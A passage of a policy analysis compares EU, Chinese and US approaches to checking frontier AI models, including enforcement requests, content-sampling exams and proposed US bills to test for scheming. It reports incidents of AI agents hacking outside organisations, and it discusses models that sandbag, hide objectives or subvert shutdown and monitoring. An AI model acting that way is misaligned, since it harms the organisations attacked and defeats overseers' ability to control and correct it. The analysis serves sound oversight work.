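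*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought exceeded the Act. A company that refuses must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

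### Reading GPT-6 Astra's safety documents as a regulator

Companies send the full Model Report to the AI Office in confidence and publish at most a summary. OpenAI's public system card and safety overview for GPT-6 Astra are a reasonable substitute because they contain much of the same information.

| What OpenAI reports | What the AI Office could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
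| Astra misbehaved severely in 34 of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, against 73 for its predecessor | The records, the scoring and whether chance could explain the gap | That the simulation resembles real use |
| The gap persists without the tasks on which a model voiced evaluation awareness | The calculation | That neither model recognised a test without saying so |
| Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor | Transcripts and the results of the monitoring tests | That the written reasoning reflects what drives the model |
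| Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour but would not treat them as substantial evidence | Apollo's report, its access and the time it had | That longer testing would not have changed the picture |

Apollo had three days to test Astra, far less than the Code's 20 business days. This doesn't prove a breach, because the Code gives that period only as an example and AISI tested Astra too. But a regulator can find and ask about this kind of discrepancy without any advance in interpretability.

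Checking for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed would take much more work. The Code requires at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and five samples from the coding simulation would have about a 0.3% chance of including one of the 34 flagged tasks. OpenAI would probably have to supply those 34 anyway, since developers must hand over any runs that materially affect their understanding of a risk. If OpenAI had overlooked another 34, the AI Office would need to read about 4,800 random samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At ten minutes each, that would take 800 hours. The AI Office has the right to request that many samples, but its unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

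Even a complete review of the transcripts would cover only what Astra did in tests. The AI Office could check them for behavior that contradicts OpenAI's published specification, but finding none would not rule out a hidden objective.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model in May, while Anthropic had made no such offer for Claude Mythos after four or five meetings. Since 2 August, the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems. A scientific panel of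 60 independent experts supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Some were about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that more than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright and training data. It dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely, because his firm represents model providers before the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

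The two also give different impressions of how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, whereas Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU law a company can often decline to answer a simple request, though it risks a fine if it answers falsely. But Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models for failing to comply with a request for information, so ignoring one would have been risky whatever its title.

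By then the AI Office had real incidents to deal with. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had hacked three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Code requires a developer to report within five days of knowing or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Unlike California's rule on loss of control, this requirement applies even if nobody died or was injured.

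The Commission took a sharper tone in September. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews article, reported that the AI Office had questioned the two companies about the incidents because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

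A later interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, suggests a slightly different sequence. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her on 9 November as saying that the office had sent specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, after an earlier, more general round. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, and whether any had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. California's incident reporting is limited in the same way.

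Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The duties apply to developers that place models on the EU market, but these agents were still being tested. A company could argue that a model it was testing in the United States was not yet on that market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly answers this by treating a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Still, a test outside Europe may or may not count as putting a system into service. The Commission has a stronger case if the same model was already available in Europe, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. But it has declined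 to say which versions are available there, according to KIberblick.

On 4 December, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. If it does, the cases will probably depend on whether the companies contained their agents properly, monitored them and reported the incidents on time. Investigators can establish all of this from records, without determining the agents' goals.

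## Rules on the values and truthfulness of model outputs in China and the United States

Under the EU's code of practice, a developer largely decides how its model should behave and then describes this to the regulator. China and the United States specify some of that behavior themselves. Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and a US executive order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. To check compliance, China samples a model's answers and counts the unacceptable ones, while American agencies mostly collect documents. Neither government tries to determine a model's values from its weights.

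### China drops "true and accurate"

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", according to DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). No developer could have complied, since every language model makes factual mistakes. If a model produced prohibited content, the draft also required its provider to prevent a recurrence within three months, through retraining or similar methods. Retraining can make such content rarer, but nobody can show that the model will never produce it again, whatever the prompt.

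The Chinese central government published the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in July, and it took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to "increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content" |
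| Training data | Providers can "ensure" that it is accurate and objective | Providers take effective measures to make it more so |
| Prohibited content | Providers prevent a repeat within three months | Providers stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Values | Content must "reflect the Socialist Core Values" | Providers and users must "uphold" them |
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |

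China's regulators dropped the deadline for retraining and the guarantee against repetition, but kept retraining as an example of how to correct a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) wrongly lists the whole retraining rule as dropped. Like California's legislators, the regulators changed the truthfulness rule to cover the developer's conduct instead of a property of the model. They softened the political rules much less, and the list of forbidden content, such as incitement to subvert the state, is almost the same in the draft and final texts.

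### An exam for models

The July measures require a security assessment for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024, TC260, a national standards committee, set numerical criteria for this assessment. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of socialist core values, including harm to the national image, and nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers in medical services.

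*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the same minimum sizes and pass marks.

| What the test measures | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
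| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything political. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects like gender and health. For the first test, people grade one sample and software grades another, and the model must reach 90% on both. The graders assess the model's answers before any filtering, so users may see a smaller share of bad answers than the graders do.

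Providers write the questions themselves. Under the 2024 document, they can also run the assessment or hire an outside firm to do it. An in-house report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The legal representative can sign in two of these roles.

The CAC also tests models itself. The Financial Times, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, reported in July 2024 that officials were asking models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba large batches of questions. An employee of one company in Hangzhou described months of trial and error before the company passed, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*,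 reported that the CAC made companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the written minimum, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, so the government's testing is much less well documented than the companies' own.

There is no separate pass mark for truthfulness. The 31 risks include some falsehoods, such as "false and harmful information" and gross errors in medical services. Otherwise, the assessor checks whether the provider's technical documents include measures to improve accuracy.

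The 2025 standard takes a similar approach to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Providers must inspect their models for backdoors regularly, and the assessor reviews the detection method and the records of its use. A provider can therefore pass this part with a method that fails to detect backdoors.

### What a 90% score says about other prompts

Take a model that gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 sampled questions, the lowest passing score. The usual 95% margin of error is

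$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.019$$

so its true success rate on questions of this kind is probably between 88% and 92%. If a service receives ten million prompts a day and one in 1,000 resembles the test questions, the model will produce about 1,000 unacceptable answers daily before filtering. A perfect score would be far better evidence, but would still be consistent with about 30 a day.

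The score is also an average over very different subjects. A bank of 2,000 questions may include only 50 about separatism, and a model that fails all 50 but answers everything else well will score about 97.5%. The refusal test isn't much more likely to catch it. If 20 of its 500 questions concern separatism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and the pass mark allows 15 failures. The model would pass about 95% of the time, though the CAC's own questions would presumably expose such a crude fault.

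These figures apply only to prompts like those in the bank. The 2025 standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to train the model and then testing the model again. A provider that uses the same questions in the official assessment can raise its score, but a pass then partly measures memorization. Providers must update their banks at least once a month, which helps only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

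### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It applies to the government's own purchases and expresses reluctance to regulate models in the private market. Its examples of what the administration objected to include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Under the order, agencies may "procure only those LLMs [large language models] developed in accordance with" two principles.

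The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to acknowledge uncertainty and to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

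That exception makes the order less strict than its title suggests. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle's requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The order also requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, to "account for technical limitations". However, a vendor that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time must pay for removing the model.

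OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores
- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

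If the planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more information, such as details of training, content filters, red-teaming, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. It should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. OMB restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and sets no test or pass mark. Its guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

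The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had trouble turning the principles into a contract. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft removed that qualifier, so contractors had to ensure compliance. The version that became mandatory on 19 October requires only "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman says the changes show "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Three years earlier, China's regulators had made a similar change, replacing a requirement to guarantee results with one to make an effort.

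The Defense Department relies partly on complaints. Its October 2026 guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to written notice of an output that may violate the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A single bad answer in real use is enough to start this process, which avoids one weakness of sampling. But somebody has to notice the answer, and a subtle slant is hard to see in a single answer.

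### Testing neutrality with pairs of prompts

Agencies can request extra evidence, including the results and methods of the developer's own bias tests. OMB's example is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". The developer sends the model two requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and one for an essay opposing them. Graders then compare the answers on points such as the quality of the arguments, the number of caveats and whether the model refused.

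A slant in one pair means little, so the number of pairs matters. If a model refuses 3 of 100 requests from one side and 9 of 100 from the other, the difference could be chance, but a difference of 30 and 90 out of 1,000 almost certainly isn't. OMB doesn't specify how many pairs a vendor should use, who should choose the topics or who should grade the answers, so two vendors' scores may not be comparable.

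Equal treatment can also conflict with the truth-seeking principle. If the evidence has settled a claim, a model that argued equally well for and against it would score very well for balance, but half of its essays would mislead the reader. Somebody has to decide which questions are settled and which are matters of opinion, and the political dispute is often about that decision.

Prompt pairs are even weaker evidence of intention. A model may lean to one side because its developer wanted it to or because its training data leaned that way, and its answers would look the same in either case. System prompts and training instructions are better evidence of what a developer intended, so for this part of the order, OMB's preference for documents makes more sense than an exam like China's would.

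### How approved models behave in use

OMB set no pass mark, so researchers have no group of passing American models whose later behaviour they could check. They have some evidence about Chinese models, but none of it gives a failure rate.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, using accounts located in New York and questions in simplified Chinese. All three followed the government's positions closely, and repeated official language word for word when a question touched on one-party rule or the current leadership. The chatbots therefore show the required behaviour outside the official exam, and for users whose accounts aren't in China. But companies prepare most carefully for these subjects, so the test is weak evidence of how the chatbots respond to unusual prompts or deliberate attempts to get around the rules.

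The behaviour can persist after another company retrains the model. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) examined models that Japanese companies had built by retraining Chinese ones, and found that some still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. This suggests that the original developers had changed the models themselves and not just added filters. It also gives American agencies a good reason to ask about changes made for foreign regulators, since a reseller may not know which behaviours its model has kept from the original.

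In one three-month period, Chinese authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Some of it may have come from models that had passed the exam. The figure can't be used to judge how well the exam works, because it doesn't separate those models' outputs from those of unapproved tools, or content that users deliberately elicited from content that models produced unprompted.

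### Can sampled answers stand in for values?

China's regulators have a fairly good case for sampling because they want to control what the public reads. A model that always gave the approved answer would serve that purpose even if its underlying values differed. The regulators also have commercial reasons to accept 90%. The July 2023 measures give equal weight to development and security, and Semafor reports that some officials worry about holding back Chinese AI through overregulation. The Party's standard, however objectionable, is also easier to test than neutrality because the Party decides what the right answer is.

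Critics of the American order mostly object to the standard itself, and testing a larger sample wouldn't answer their objections. A paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’*, calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the order wrongly assumes a well-designed model produces neutral truth, and that it treats efforts to reduce discrimination as political interference. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told FedScoop that she doesn't know what GSA means by "unsolicited ideological content", which the government reserves the right to look for.

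GSA's March draft would have made this vagueness worse by letting the government test models for bias and truthfulness without revealing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Secrecy would keep developers from training models on the test questions, but a contractor that lost its contract over a secret test of an undefined quality would have little chance of showing that the test was wrong. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the topics, the grading rules and the pass mark.

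Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often a model gives unacceptable answers to familiar kinds of question, provided that someone has defined "unacceptable", but it is a poor way to learn what the model will do when carrying out a task. Most of China's 31 risks concern the content of a model's output. A model could pass tests for all 31 and still sabotage code or evade its operator's monitoring. Members of Congress had this kind of behaviour in mind when they proposed government tests for scheming.

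## US federal bills that would have the government test for scheming

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the US Department of Energy test frontier models for scheming. Other members of Congress have since proposed banning superintelligence, letting the government block unsafe releases, and creating emergency powers over dangerous models. None of these proposals has become law. They differ most in what the government could do after a bad test result.

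| Proposal | Who would check models | What could follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | A new programme in the Department of Energy | A report to the developer, and advice to Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Refusal of approval, removal of capabilities, or destruction of the system |
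| Senate duty-of-care draft | Auditors sent by the Commerce Department | Possibly a block on release, which the company could challenge in court |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside checkers, with government oversight | An emergency order, if the danger is serious and immediate |

### How S. 2938 defines scheming and loss of control

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) covers systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It defines "scheming behavior" as "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators". The bill's examples are "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. This definition is broader than the usual meaning of scheming because it includes a model that deceives its developer even if the model has no unintended goal.

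The bill lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario". In one, a system "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators". In another, it merely "behaves contrary to its instruction". The bill sets no minimum harm for either, so a chatbot that writes 600 words when its operator's instructions allow 500 arguably meets the definition.

The programme must collect data on the "likelihood of adverse AI incidents", which include scheming and every loss-of-control scenario. Under a literal reading, that likelihood is close to 100% for any widely used model. The testers would have to count serious incidents separately, and even then the rate would depend heavily on the test. In AISI's hacking exercises, stricter instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of attacks about thirtyfold, and a report to Congress could truthfully give the rate with or without those instructions.

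### Developers must take part but don't have to pass

S. 2938 requires developers to "participate in the program" and to give the energy secretary any materials the secretary needs and requests, which may include code, training data and model weights. Nobody may deploy a covered model without complying. The fine is "not less than $1,000,000 per day", with no upper limit, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

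The bill does not make release depend on test results. The programme would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and could recommend ways to contain them. A developer that had met both duties under the bill could lawfully release its model even if the programme found that the model schemes. An earlier bill, which lapsed, would have gone further. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), it would have created a review office and prohibited the deployment of risky models.

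S. 2938 only requires the programme to "offer" testing, and nothing in the text explicitly requires the tests to finish before a model is released. The energy secretary could argue that participating in the programme includes waiting for the results, but a developer that wanted to release sooner could dispute that. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before release, which is probably what the sponsors intend.

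MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a research institute that worries about superintelligence, supports the bill but faults it for not requiring developers to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The bill may require more than this suggests, because a company counts as a developer once it takes "steps to initiate a training run", and its duty to hand over materials doesn't depend on releasing anything. However, a covered system is one that "was trained" past the threshold, so a company could argue that it has no such duty until training passes that point. The ban on deployment clearly doesn't apply to internal use, even though OpenAI's agents were still in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face.

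### What the Energy Department could learn

The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. Its tests would have to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques that testers expect in real use, and its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. It would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible.

With access to the weights, testers could retrain a model to undo any sandbagging. Access would help less in finding hidden objectives, since the best tools in AuditBench needed only a model's outputs. The department would therefore have unusually good access but no reliable test for scheming as the bill defines it.

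Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. If setting up the programme took the full 90 days, that would leave 270 days to collect evidence. Testers could document bad behaviour in that time but would struggle to develop a certification test and show that it works. The secretary would have to update the plan at least once a year. The programme would also have to propose what the government could do, including nationalisation, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

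The bill cites no technical study to support its tests. Its purpose is to produce such evidence and give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight". It authorises no money and sets no staffing level, leaving the secretary to suggest extra funding in the plan, after most of the first year's work is done. The Energy Department has supercomputers, staff with security clearances and nuclear weapons experts, and it has worked with Anthropic to test models for nuclear risks. It would still need to hire alignment researchers, for whom AI companies compete.

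### What CAISI can test now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that began as the US AI Safety Institute, already tests AI models for the government. It is much better equipped to measure capabilities and security than goals. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

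Results like these could support a rule on resistance to known attacks, but they reveal little about what a model would do if it were hiding a goal. More staff would let CAISI run more tests, but nobody has invented a method for testing how such a model would behave.

CAISI also has no statutory right to test a model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer frontier models for a 30-day government review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. But Roll Call (2026) describes the government reviews as cyber reviews, so they probably focus on hacking. A House discussion draft from the same month, the Great American AI Act, would write CAISI into law and have the commerce secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking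 the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would make the office harder to abolish but would not specify how it should test for scheming.

### A ban enforced by removing capabilities

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

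The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence shortly before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Prosecutors could have argued that some existing models already did. The definition in the announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires an AI to exceed human performance "across most domains", or to have "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". Nobody can safely test the second criterion directly, so officials would have to infer it from narrower tests of skills such as hacking and biology.

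The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". These are hard to separate from useful skills. A coding agent that can edit files and stop programs can also disable a shutdown script, and an authorised security test may involve the same steps as a criminal attack. Removing these skills would make the model much worse at programming, so a developer would more likely train it not to misuse them. The department would then have to verify the model's alignment, because it would need to confirm how the model tends to behave, including when nobody is watching.

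It is hard to confirm that a developer has removed a capability from a model, even when the capability depends mostly on specific knowledge. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several methods of making a model forget facts. When they retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts, its accuracy on the others recovered to 88% of the original level. Most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights, although the model no longer revealed it when asked ordinary questions.

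The pause would last until the department was running and had established "clear rules and model review processes". The announcement doesn't require those processes to be able to detect scheming. The department could give in to industry pressure and end the pause with weak reviews, or it could be cautious, demand evidence that nobody can produce, and approve no models.

Scientific advisers would help the department with these choices, but only after Congress passed the bill. For now the sponsors rely on recent incidents and on endorsements from AI company employees such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. These employees are well placed to judge the danger, but their support is much weaker evidence that a new department could carry out the reviews.

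### The Senate's duty of care

In a third group of legislators, Republican majority leader John Thune, Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that negotiators also aim to let the government block models it considers unsafe, and to override some state laws. Companies could challenge a block in federal court.

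According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". These accounts rely on unnamed aides and a lobbyist. In mid-September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that nobody had published the bill's text and that the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the tests.

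The negotiators also seem to expect different things from testing. Cruz says the bill is about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which testers can partly assess by measuring what a model knows and can do. Klobuchar wants government experts to "verify and test models to make sure AI is safe", a broad phrase that doesn't specify what they would test for.

If a company challenged a block in court, the outcome could depend on who had the burden of proof. For example, Apollo's inconclusive results for GPT-6 Astra would not much help the government prove that Astra was unsafe, or help OpenAI prove that it was safe. A judge could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, so legislators need to specify in the bill who has the burden.

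The government can already stop some models without such a law. Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export controls and restored it on 1 July after officials lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Congressman Ted Lieu attributes the restrictions to the models' hacking capabilities. Officials could therefore act on the models' capabilities without determining the models' goals.

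### Emergency powers that start with an incident

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists provisions for safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Under the act, states could adopt stricter rules.

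Maloy, a Republican, says that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide release, and that outsiders would check their work. These requirements concern conduct and evidence, which a checker can examine. The emergency power is harder to assess because the sponsors are still asking experts how to word the bill. Officials could readily use it against a model that was already attacking computers, but they would struggle to use it against one with a hidden objective, since the danger might not look immediate until the model acted.

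The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in 2026, is more specific about what would trigger government action. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after certain incidents, including the model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, concealing its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. One documented incident would be enough, so officials wouldn't have to prove that a model had no hidden objective, but they would depend on somebody noticing the incident. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

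### Should Congress legislate before the tests exist?

MIRI argues for going ahead with a mandatory programme, which would build the government's technical capacity, give Congress regular reports, and establish that the state can require frontier developers to submit to evaluation. Researchers also need access to frontier models to improve the tests, and companies can withhold that access under a voluntary scheme. Waiting for researchers to perfect the tests first could therefore mean waiting indefinitely.

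The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, takes the opposite view in its review of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which it says "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and government purchasing rules would all rely on methods that don't exist yet. Congress could fund those methods first. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another House bill, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

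This objection is much stronger against a licensing system than against S. 2938. If federal approval had depended on the auditors' first verdicts in the sandbagging study, the government would have blocked three honest models and approved a deceptive one. Under S. 2938, the same verdicts would have produced five reports, four of them wrong, and researchers could have learned from the errors.

Under S. 2938, much of the testing would be classified, so outside scientists would find it harder to spot bad methods. The government would also hold copies of valuable weights, which foreign spies would try to steal. Developers required to go through the federal programme could easily advertise having done so as a mark of safety. Congress could reduce these problems by publishing the test methods, examining the weights on the developers' own premises, and allowing more than a year before asking for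 a licensing plan. It would also have to fund the programme from the start.

### After the November 2026 elections

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no further action as of June 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn included the same Energy Department programme in a larger AI bill. The superintelligence ban has also been introduced. The Senate negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and the SAFE AI Act was still an outline in November. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

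The next Congress will have new leadership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Sanders and Casar had said that their ban should be a top priority if Democrats won, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda and its Commerce Committee, respectively, so their draft is likely to change most, particularly its limits on state laws.

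Democrats still can't pass a contested bill alone, because they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate in the Senate. Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, because he considers existing powers adequate. Overriding a veto would take every Democrat plus about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Bipartisan bills such as S. 2938 and the SAFE AI Act are more likely to attract those Republicans than a ban on superintelligence is.

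Democrats also disagree about who should write the legislation. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Meanwhile, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government halt dangerous models, and was prepared to advance it without her Republican co-author.

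## Licensed private auditors in California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the work of checking AI companies to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are government-licensed private bodies that assess AI developers or their models. California adopted a voluntary version in September 2026, and Illinois will require narrower annual audits from 2028. An auditor can usually tell from records whether a company kept its promises, but it is much harder to tell whether the company's precautions are good enough, because that may depend on what its model would do in situations nobody has tested.

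### Regulation as a market

In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one but could choose which, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target. This works best when officials can measure the outcome, as they can with car crashes but not with a model's hidden objectives.

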